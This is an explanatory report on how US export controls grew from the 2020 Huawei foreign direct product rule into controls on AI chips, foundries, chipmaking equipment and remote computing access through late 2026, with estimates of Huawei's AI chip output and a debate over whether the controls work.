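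Huawei's business has changed, though. Consumer revenue in 2025 was still 29 per cent below its 2020 level, after growing only 1.6 per cent that year. Huawei was again the top seller of phones in China, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by Black Belt News Network, but it had not regained its former place in the world market. China accounted for 70 per cent of Huawei's total revenue, up from 59 per cent in 2019. Newer businesses, including electrical equipment, cloud computing, AI chips and cars, have made up for much of the lost consumer revenue. The car brands in Huawei's alliance delivered about 242,000 vehicles in the first half of 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei Profit Plunges as R&D Spending Hits Record High* (2026).

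Replacing foreign suppliers has also been expensive. Net profit fell 36 per cent to 23.8 billion yuan in the same half-year, as research spending and memory chip prices rose. Baptista links the result to the cost of reducing Huawei's reliance on foreign technology. That cost is probably the most lasting effect of the 2020 rules on the company.

The network business has changed least. Its revenue has grown by a few per cent a year since 2022, and Huawei remains the leading supplier of radio access equipment in much of the world. The rules were aimed at Huawei's 5G network business but did most of their damage to its phone business, partly because Huawei chose to protect networks over phones.

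### What the allies had feared

Britain banned new purchases from Huawei in July 2020, two months before TSMC's last shipment, when Huawei's carrier sales were close to a record. If a chip shortage influenced any ally, it was one they expected, since it had not happened yet. In the September 2020 interview that Chan wrote up, Triolo said the American campaign against Huawei had gained traction "in part" because the restrictions raised doubts about whether the company could succeed in allied markets. He named no government, and only Britain and, less clearly, Canada gave reasons of this kind. But his account explains how a chip rule could lose Huawei a contract while it still had plenty of stock. An operator choosing a network for 20 years has to consider what the supplier will be able to deliver in the tenth, and in 2020 nobody knew what Huawei could supply that far ahead.

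The NCSC expected the rule to affect Huawei's supply within 3 to 12 months, but Huawei's carrier revenue shows no sign of this, and the German operators that took the risk kept buying from it. The NCSC's forecast was better on its main objection, which was that it could not inspect redesigned equipment with confidence. Judging by the teardown, Huawei did replace American parts with Chinese ones. British inspectors would have had even less chance of assessing the foundry and supply chain behind its new phone processor than the redesigns they turned down in 2020.

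## How the Huawei rule was extended to AI chips

Footnote 1 applied only to Huawei and its listed affiliates. For a year and a half BIS did not extend the rule to anyone else, so other Chinese companies could generally have TSMC make AI chips to their designs and ship them to China without a US licence. From February 2022 BIS wrote a series of new foreign direct product rules. These still claimed jurisdiction through American tools and software, but the trigger was now a whole country, a planned use or the speed of the chip.

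### Russia, February 2022

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS applied the method to a whole country. The older FDPR also used country lists, but it covered only goods under national security controls. The Russia rule covered foreign-made goods from across the Commerce Control List if they were produced with American software or technology, or by a plant derived from either. BIS added a stricter version for Russian military users, marked with a new footnote 3 on the Entity List. It covered almost everything, including ordinary goods not on the control list, much as footnote 1 did for Huawei.

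BIS also exempted exports from 32 countries, among them Britain, Japan and the EU members, because they were adopting similar controls of their own. The Huawei rule had no such exemption, so in 2020 a foundry in a friendly country had to apply for a US license to supply Huawei, regardless of its own government's position on the company.

### October 2022: chips above a threshold

On 7 October 2022, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created three foreign direct product rules aimed at AI chips and supercomputers in China.

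The advanced computing rule covered all chips above a set performance level, and computers containing them, if they were bound for China, regardless of who had designed the chips or was buying them. The supercomputer rule covered foreign-made items of any kind if the supplier knew they were for a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer by its computing power and physical size. BIS also added a footnote 4 for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, which again covered items of any kind.

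Footnote 4 is the closest copy of the Huawei rule. It repeats the two August 2020 tests for whether a sale is connected with the listed company. Its list of American software and technology contains all 16 codes from the Huawei rule and two more for encryption. The advanced computing rule uses nearly the same list. Like footnote 1, both rules can cover an item because of either the software and technology used to make it or the factory's equipment.

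BIS gave the same reason as in the Huawei case for expecting this to work. In describing the 2022 controls, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) calls it "extremely challenging" to exceed the chip thresholds without American technology, software and tools.

The October rule also barred Americans, wherever they lived, from helping Chinese plants to develop or make advanced chips without a licence, even if every item involved was outside US jurisdiction. An American engineer could now break US export law by servicing a Japanese machine in a Chinese factory. The Huawei rules had no equivalent provision, and the 2019 Entity listing had mostly not restricted services.

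### How BIS scores a chip

A rule aimed at one company can identify it by name, but to control AI chips for a whole country, BIS had to define them in a way that excluded phones and laptops. It chose arithmetic speed as the criterion because training an AI model consists largely of multiplying numbers and adding up the results.

The score is called total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP}=2\times\text{MacTOPS}\times\text{bit length}$$

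MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of "multiply-accumulate" steps, in trillions per second. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip processes. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both, so a company can't lower its score by quoting a different format. If a chip can work in several formats, the highest score counts.

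A data-centre chip that performs 200 trillion multiply-accumulate steps a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 200 × 16, or 6,400, which is a third above the threshold of 4,800. Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for training AI models when BIS was writing the rule, has a TPP of 4,992. BIS probably set the threshold just below that figure on purpose.

The 2022 rule covered chips that met a threshold for computing speed and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, on the theory that training a large model takes many chips working together. The second condition made the rule easy to avoid. Nvidia slowed the A100's connections to 400 gigabytes a second, kept its computing speed the same, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800.

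### October 2023

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to more AI chips by removing the requirement that a chip exceed a set speed for exchanging data with other chips. BIS later wrote that it had learned of uncontrolled chips whose ability to train AI models was "nearly comparable" to that of the controlled ones.

Dropping one test created a new temptation, to split a fast chip into smaller ones that each scored below 4,800. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres:

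$$\text{performance density}=\frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{die area}}$$

A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is now in the strictest category if its density is 5.92 or more. If the example chip, with its TPP of 6,400, measures 800 square millimetres, its density is 8. Cutting it in half would reduce the TPP of each piece to 3,200 but leave the density at 8, so both halves would still be in the strictest category. To get out of that category, the designer would have to spread the same 3,200 over a larger piece of silicon. At 800 square millimetres the density would fall to 4, which would still put the chip in a second, somewhat milder category. Silicon is expensive, so lowering the density this way raises the cost of the chip.

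The 2023 update also extended the rule to more countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a presumption of denial for Macau and all 22 countries under a US arms embargo, and a worldwide licence requirement for companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in any of these places. BIS also required licences for a longer list of countries to make diversion harder.

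With Huawei, BIS had to find affiliates and list them by name, which it did in three rounds. The headquarters test for AI chips removed that need. A subsidiary in Singapore, for example, needed a licence if its parent company was headquartered in China, even if BIS had never listed it.

BIS also continued to list companies. In October 2023 it gave 13 more Chinese organisations the footnote 4 designation, so that foundries could identify them as designers of advanced chips without doing any calculations.

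### December 2024: from chips to the machines that make them

In December 2024 BIS used the method against China's own foundries. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the aims were to delay China's development of advanced AI and to impair its attempt to build its own semiconductor industry. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two more product rules. One covered certain foreign-made chipmaking machines going to China or another country under an arms embargo. The other covered a wider range of equipment for 16 organisations marked with footnote 5 on the Entity List. BIS also put export controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor.

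In 2020, chips were subject to the EAR if they were made with American tools. The 2024 rules extended this approach to foreign machines that contain such chips. Almost every modern machine contains a chip, and almost every foundry uses American tools. A Korean etching machine could therefore be subject to the EAR solely because it has a controller chip from Taiwan, even if no American engineering went into the machine itself.

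BIS again exempted a group of countries with their own controls, including Japan and the Netherlands, the two most important suppliers outside the United States. It took this exemption from the Russia rule, not the Huawei one.

Six weeks later BIS widened the rule for footnote 5 organisations, which had initially covered 16 of them. The rule now also applied when a supplier knew equipment was going to a covered facility making advanced logic or memory chips, even if the facility's owner was not on the list.

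### January 2025: foundries must assume the worst

A performance threshold can be harder to apply than a list of names, because TSMC knows who its customer is but may not know how fast the customer's chip will be. BIS noted that contracts could forbid a foundry to examine a design file, and that it is difficult to work out a chip's performance from the file anyway. A customer could also order chips below the threshold and have another company package several of them into one powerful processor.

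In October 2023, BIS began telling foundries to be suspicious of any design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the threshold. It said the danger of designers lying about their chips was "not hypothetical" and described Chinese companies buying through intermediaries and shell companies.

The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 reversed the burden. BIS told foundries and packaging companies to presume that every logic chip made on a process of 16/14 nanometres or better was a controlled data-centre chip. The foundry needed a licence to ship it, to any destination, unless it could overcome the presumption in one of these ways:

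- **By designer.** The US government had approved the designer, or the designer counted as "authorized". ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* adds that the designer also had to attest that the chip's performance was below the control level.
- **By the foundry's own count.** The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and attested that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
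- **By an approved packager's count.** One of 24 approved packaging companies gave the same attestation.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for shipments in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

Transistor count is a cruder measure than TPP, but it is harder to lie about. A foundry can estimate it without relying on the customer's datasheet, by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre. If the 800-square-millimetre example comes from a process with 90 million transistors per square millimetre, the estimate is 72 billion, far over the limit.

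BIS initially approved 33 designers, nearly all American, European, Japanese or Taiwanese companies such as Nvidia, Infineon, Sony and MediaTek. A larger group of "authorized" designers consisted of those with headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries and no ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country, as long as they gave the foundry information to pass on to BIS. They were to lose that status from April 2026 unless they applied for approval, but BIS (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026.

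A company headquartered in China can never be approved. BIS reasoned that such companies might come under "significant pressure" to give foundries false information. The United States made the same argument about Huawei's 5G equipment. In both cases, the concern is that the Chinese government can pressure the company, whether or not the company has ever lied.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The same week, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* lists its main elements as a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips, new exceptions to that requirement, and controls on the weights of closed AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Close allies would have got chips freely, while most other countries would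 have faced limits on the computing power they could import.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the two January rules as working together to close off China's access to advanced computing. The foundry rule's worldwide licence requirement was also in the same paragraph of the regulations that the Diffusion Rule had rewritten, and this legal link later caused trouble.

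On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. But BIS left the rule in the regulations for another 18 months. The rule had replaced the older country-by-country requirements with a worldwide one, and it was unclear whether the older ones applied again once BIS stopped enforcing the new one.

The chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule was still in force. He wrote that Huawei had obtained millions of chips through exports of unpackaged chips to designers outside China, the kind of export the rule was meant to restrict. Licence requirements for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries were in similar doubt. At the end of May 2026 the Commerce Department said it would enforce them. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*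 attributed the gap to the May 2025 announcement and noted that data centres could keep the chips they had. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap.

Meanwhile the administration relaxed controls on some sales to China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026. The ceiling is a TPP of 21,000, more than four times the level at which controls begin and high enough to include Nvidia's H200. In August 2020, BIS had similarly given 4G items for Huawei a milder review than 5G ones. In both cases the government loosened only its licensing policy, which it can tighten again quickly, without narrowing its jurisdiction.

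### The Ascend guidance of May 2025

On the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS published guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, which compete with Nvidia's AI chips. The agency said the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had probably been developed or produced in violation of US export law.

The reasoning goes back to 2020. Ascend chips meet the performance threshold. Huawei designed them, probably with American software, and any foundry that made them almost certainly used American machines. They are therefore subject to the EAR, and making them or transferring them to Huawei required a licence. An older provision, General Prohibition Ten, forbids anyone to buy, sell, use or service an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. By publishing its suspicion, BIS made it harder for buyers to claim they did not know of a violation.

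The guidance therefore applied to Huawei's customers. The earlier rules had left them free to buy its products, but in 2025 a data-centre company in Malaysia or Germany risked breaking American law by using a Huawei processor. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Within about a day, the agency replaced this statement with a warning about the risks of using the chips.

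Softening the guidance was sensible because the stronger version was legally unsound. Guidance cannot create a new prohibition, and General Prohibition Ten depends on what the user knew about a particular violation. The softer text still gave cautious banks and cloud companies a reason to avoid Huawei.

### The affiliates rule, still suspended

In September 2025 BIS tried to extend the Entity List's restrictions to subsidiaries, as the headquarters test had done with the restrictions on AI chips. Under the affiliates rule, any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties would face the same restrictions as its owners, without BIS having to identify and list it. Cleary Gottlieb's *US Significantly Expands Export Control Restricted Party Lists to Reach Affiliates* gives the example of a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia, which the new rule would cover even though the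 company's Chinese listing had not.

BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year in November 2025, during a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension through 10 January 2027, so the rule is not in force as of early December 2026. The suspension has little effect on advanced AI chips, because the headquarters test already covers Chinese subsidiaries. For ordinary goods, BIS still has to list affiliates one at a time.

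### November 2026: renting instead of buying

Every rule up to this point applied when someone received an item. A Chinese company that rented time on chips in a Malaysian data centre received only the results of its calculations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces the official position to January 2009, when BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. BIS confirmed this in 2014.

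By 2026 many members of Congress regarded that position as a loophole, and the House had passed a bill to close it. A scandal then prompted the administration to act. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In an unusual step, BIS stated in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

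BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, on the president's orders.

BIS regulated the chips and kept the part of the 2009 position that computing power is not itself an export. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. That equals 1,875 of the example chips, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100s, which score roughly 15,800 each.

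Operators cannot avoid the control by dividing the work among several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share workloads. They also cannot avoid it by putting American chips in a foreign-made server, because the de minimis rule does not apply. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company needs a licence at that point, even if the Chinese company took no part in the original sale. BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, and it will review licence applications case by case.

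Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable. The objection is fair, because BIS had told companies for 17 years that remote access was outside its controls. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of the existing ones, which describes its purpose reasonably well, but the operators had relied on the agency's earlier guidance.

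The notice also extends licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier reports the sale. American cloud companies can therefore equip data centres in Malaysia without the licence their Malaysian competitors need.

In 2026 BIS also published a warning to governments that tolerate evasion, as well as to companies. The possible penalties it listed include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower standing in the export control system. In 2020, by contrast, the NCSC had to guess what Washington would do if Huawei found a way around the rule.

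BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept one of its less noticed parts, the worldwide scope of the product rule for advanced computing chips. The November controls depend on that scope. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, and a chip can go from there to Brazil without entering the United States. If the product rule didn't cover shipments to Brazil, the chip might not be subject to the EAR, and BIS then couldn't require a license for it.

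### The rules side by side

| Rule | What triggers it | American technology that counts | What it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote 1, August 2020 | A named company: Huawei | 16 codes for electronics, computers and telecoms | Items of any kind |
| Russia, February 2022 | A country, with a stricter version for named military users | Many more codes than for Huawei | Anything on the control list; almost anything for the military users |
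| Advanced computing, October 2022 | A country: China at first | The Huawei codes and a few more | Chips above the threshold, and computers containing them |
| Supercomputers, October 2022 | An end use: supercomputers in China | Nearly the same codes | Items of any kind |
| Footnote 4, October 2022 | Named companies: 28 at first | The Huawei codes and two for encryption | Items of any kind |
| Chipmaking equipment, December 2024 | Embargoed countries, including China | Chipmaking codes, or a chip in the machine made with American tools | Specified machines |
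| Footnote 5, December 2024 | 16 named organisations, later also advanced plants | As above | A wider range of machines |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Any country | As for advanced computing | Advanced AI chips and the weights of powerful closed models |
| Foundry presumption, January 2025 | An advanced production process | As for advanced computing | Logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or better, unless rebutted |
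| Remote access, November 2026 | An end use, plus five more countries | As for advanced computing | Chips above the threshold |

The third column barely changes between Huawei and the AI chips, which is the best evidence that the AI chip rules derive from the Huawei rule. BIS kept the 2020 rule's claim that an American tool anywhere in the factory is enough to give it jurisdiction, its coverage of items with no American content, its low-sensitivity codes and the idea of attaching a product rule to a footnote. BIS's additions are mostly in the second and fourth columns, and it also added limits on what Americans may do.

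Those additions came from other, older controls. The United States had limited exports of computers by speed since the Cold War, using a series of formulas of which TPP is the latest. It had also long forbidden Americans to support foreign missile and nuclear weapons programmes, wherever the parts came from.

Officials have been less explicit than the texts about how the chip controls draw on the Huawei rule. BIS's history of the controls, in the January 2025 notice, begins in October 2022 and does not mention Huawei. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Kevin Wolf, the former head of export administration, who told The New York Times Magazine that the Huawei rule "subjected all semiconductors on the planet to American law" because every foundry uses some American tools. That is too broad for 2020, when the rule applied only to chips connected with Huawei, but it accurately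 describes what the legal theory made possible. Wolf did not call the Huawei rule a model for the later controls.

### One chip under four sets of rules

Suppose a company in Shanghai designs the example chip, which has a TPP of 6,400 and connections that run at 600 gigabytes a second. TSMC makes it on a 7-nanometre process with American machines and ships it to China.

At the end of 2019, TSMC needed no licence for a civilian chip like this one, even if Huawei designed it, because the old foreign direct product rule did not cover such chips.

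At the end of 2020, TSMC needed a licence to ship Huawei's chips, which BIS would presumably refuse, but it could freely ship even an identical chip to a start-up with no connection to Huawei.

By the end of 2022, the customer's name no longer matters. The chip exceeds both limits and is bound for China, so TSMC needs a licence for either customer and should expect a refusal. If the start-up used American design software, it also needs a US licence earlier, to send the design file from China to the foundry. Until the October 2023 update, it could still have avoided these restrictions by slowing the chip's connections.

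In November 2026, TSMC has to presume that the chip is controlled before any calculation. The presumption is correct here, and the Shanghai company cannot avoid the control by having the chips sent to a subsidiary in Malaysia, because the subsidiary has a Chinese parent and shipments to Malaysia now need a licence too.

The larger change affects chips well below the threshold. In May 2025 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi announced the XRING O1, a phone processor with 19 billion transistors that TSMC makes on a 3-nanometre process. Under the January 2025 rule, TSMC or an approved packager could attest that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors and ship it without a licence. The November rule closes both routes to designers with a location or ultimate parent in China, Russia and other countries of concern, and to designers in the five newly added countries, according to 이 (2026) in *美,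 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report for the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times. The only remaining route is for the designer itself to be approved or authorized.

A designer in Singapore or Brazil can apply, but a Chinese designer is not eligible, so under the published text it has no way left to rebut the presumption. TSMC would then need a licence to send Xiaomi an ordinary phone processor, as it did with Huawei after May 2020.

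## Whether the method works for AI chips

Huawei's network business survived the 2020 rules partly because base stations need few advanced chips and a stockpile can last for years. AI data centres can each need tens of thousands of chips, and their owners keep buying faster ones. A cutoff should therefore hurt an AI industry more than it hurt Huawei's network business.

Supporters of the controls rely on that difference. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, far more than most estimates, they would have about 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. The gap should widen, because Nvidia's chips improve every year while allied governments withhold the machines that SMIC, Huawei's foundry, needs to move beyond 7 nanometres. Supporters can also cite smuggling as evidence, since Chinese companies would be unlikely to pay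 smugglers for Nvidia chips if Huawei could supply enough good ones.

Some critics want tougher controls, including Welch and Schneider (2024) in *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*. In their discussion, Greg Allen of CSIS complained that Chinese buyers look for loopholes continuously, while the US government updates the controls once a year. Other critics think the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won on merit. Fuller argued in 2021 that the more companies a sanction hurts, the more companies, both Chinese and foreign, gain from helping China replace American technology. Fuller expected the Biden administration to keep the controls about as they were or loosen them, but it extended them from Huawei to all of China.

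### TSMC's silicon in Huawei's processors

In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found that TSMC had made the die, the bare piece of silicon inside the package. TSMC had stopped shipping to Huawei four years earlier. The die matched one that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the cryptocurrency company Bitmain. TSMC cut off Sophgo and alerted the US government, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

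By the lowest estimates, Huawei obtained about two million dies through intermediaries. Each Ascend 910C, a later model, uses two dies, so two million would make about a million processors, minus those spoiled in packaging. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the stock to last up to nine more months.

Under footnote 1, TSMC needed a licence only if it had "knowledge" that the dies were going to Huawei. A foundry that believed a dishonest customer could therefore supply Huawei for years without breaking that rule. But knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and TSMC had made the original Ascend 910 before the cutoff, which gave it a clue that few other suppliers would have had. Any case against TSMC would probably depend on questions such as whether its engineers should have recognised a related chip in an order from a company linked to cryptocurrency.

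Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows penalties of up to twice the value of the transactions, but BIS has settled for much less in its Huawei cases. Seagate paid about 27 per cent of the value of its sales, and Bosch paid half (Morales 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty*).

BIS responded to the TSMC case in January 2025 by telling foundries to presume that advanced chips are controlled, which largely removes the need to show what a foundry knew. However, *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that a member of the House was calling on the government to apply the rule. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption, and TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). The article lists phone,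 television and car chips among those at risk. BIS has made it much harder to deceive a foundry, but only by stopping many chips unrelated to AI.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The TSMC dies went into chips that Huawei designed. Chinese companies have also obtained many finished Nvidia chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

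That figure combines two very different practices. Smuggling was always illegal, but renting was generally legal until November 2026.

Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the 2026 scandal, has faced questions about both. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* describes the sort of warning sign a seller could have noticed.

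Data centre power capacity is another way to check where chips have gone. According to Grunewald, a company in Bangkok reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. That makes it doubtful that all the servers stayed in Thailand, though it doesn't prove that they went to China.

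The rule of November 2026 closes the legal route, but Morrison Foerster notes that for suppliers it again depends on "knowledge" at the time of the sale. A supplier that believes a false story is in much the same position as TSMC was with Sophgo. But the rule also applies to data centre operators, who can hardly claim not to know who their own customers are. Existing operators must have licences by mid-February 2027, so if the rule works, the rented share of China's computing power should fall after that.

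### How many AI chips Huawei can make

Huawei also has its own production. An Ascend processor needs dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

SMIC can probably make enough dies. SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. 3dtested, a hardware news site, reports that 20,000 wafers a month could be enough for several million AI chips a year.

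Memory is scarcer, and Huawei used foreign HBM that it had bought while the sales were legal. In the discussion published by Welch and Schneider, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that China took about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM sales and that most of this memory ended up in Huawei's AI products. BIS restricted these sales in December 2024 but gave a month's notice, and Schneider predicted that planeloads of memory would fly to China over the holidays. Huawei had stocked up in this way in the months between the two chip rules of 2020.

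According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis thought the stockpile would cover about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs and run out by the end of 2025. It expected CXMT, China's leading memory maker, to produce two million HBM stacks in 2026. Each 910C needs about eight, so two million would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 processors.

The research group Epoch AI also treats memory as the limit for now. Its estimate for 2026 includes stockpiled and smuggled HBM as well as lower-performance substitutes.

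| Estimate | Main assumption | Huawei's output |
|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations | Two million AI chips in 2026 | About 4% of Nvidia's computing power, then 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI | Every source of memory, including smuggling | Under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese memory only | Possibly around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 |
| SemiAnalysis, in The Decoder | Chinese memory only | 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 |

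The estimates are fairly consistent. If two million chips amount to 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, 300,000 similar chips amount to 0.6 per cent, which is close to Epoch AI's figure for Chinese memory alone. But the estimates are less independent than they look, because Epoch compiles its figures for Huawei's chip volumes from outside analysts, probably including SemiAnalysis.

The sources disagree more about what holds Huawei back. The Council on Foreign Relations blames SMIC's 7-nanometre process, while SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese production grows towards 2030, leaving each chip's weaker performance as the main problem. This affects policy because controls on memory and memory-making equipment would have the most effect in the next few years, while controls on chipmaking machines would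 matter more later.

### How good the chips are

Analysts usually convert chips into "H100-equivalents" by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this method but warns that arithmetic speed is an incomplete measure. Even a processor with a high peak speed does no useful work while it waits for data from memory.

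Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 processors and delivers about 300 petaflops, or 300,000 trillion operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about 780 trillion per processor. If the figure refers to 16-bit numbers, as is usual, each processor has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,500, roughly four-fifths of the H100's 15,800. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022 and has since released much faster chips. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking more processors, but its system draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable system.

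Tom's Hardware places Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR between the H100 and the H200. The ranking is less precise than it sounds, because those two Nvidia chips have the same peak arithmetic speed and differ in their memory. Another estimate puts the 950PR at 2.8 times the speed of the H20, a slower chip Nvidia designed for China, but it relies on a 4-bit number format that the H20 doesn't support natively.

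In September 2026, Huawei brought the training version of its next processor, the Ascend 960, forward by nine months, but admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

### A rival with a protected market

Huawei can make a tiny share of the world's AI computing power and still dominate its home market. Deng (2026) reported in June, in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, that the two companies were set to lead the market for AI server chips as Nvidia retreated. In December 2025, the research firm TrendForce had expected domestic suppliers to take about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reported a much higher forecast by other analysts. Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue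 for the year.

These shares are good evidence that Huawei gained customers, but they don't show that it has enough chips to supply them. A company can easily win 90 per cent of a market when its main competitor can't sell there.

China was already investing in its chip industry before the controls, but the timing of its spending is fairly persuasive evidence that Huawei's listing changed its priorities. The government launched its main chip investment fund in 2014, and Fuller found that the first round of spending put only 4.2 per cent into chipmaking equipment and materials. China did not change course in 2018, when the United States imposed tariffs on its chips and briefly cut off ZTE. It gave more to equipment and design software in a second round in July 2019, two months after the listing, though more spending does not guarantee good equipment.

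After the wider controls of October 2022, Chinese companies bought more foreign machines, so the early results were not simply a move towards self-reliance. In the discussion that Welch and Schneider published, Patel said that China's share of sales at the big equipment makers rose from around 30 per cent to the high forties. Allen thought that Chinese buyers had stockpiled three to five years' worth of machines. This equipment helps SMIC make dies today and postpones the point when Chinese factories will have to depend on Chinese tools.

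Economists can try to separate the effects by comparing companies on the Entity List with similar ones that are not. In its simplest form the comparison is

$$Y_{it}=a_i+g_t+\beta L_{it}+e_{it}$$

$Y_{it}$ is a measure of company $i$'s innovation in year $t$, such as its patents. $a_i$ captures lasting differences between companies, $g_t$ captures changes that affect all companies in a given year, and $L_{it}$ is 1 once BIS has listed the company. $e_{it}$ is everything else, and $\beta$ is the estimated effect of being listed.

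There are at least three reasons to be cautious about taking a positive $\beta$ as support for the critics. BIS tends to list companies because they are advancing quickly, so their patent counts might have risen anyway. Beijing may give listed companies extra subsidies, in which case $\beta$ measures the combined effect of the controls and the subsidies. A company that has to reinvent an American component may file many patents and still end up with a worse product. Much of Huawei's extra research spending after 2020, for example, presumably went on replacing parts it could once have bought.

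The evidence up to late 2026 supports the supporters' claim that denial has limited how many AI chips China can make. The critics' prediction is mostly about the 2030s, when Chinese memory and equipment may be good enough for the customers Huawei has gained in the meantime.

### What American suppliers lost

The controls also took customers away from American companies. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024) used supplier-customer data to compare US companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls with similar companies that had no such customers.

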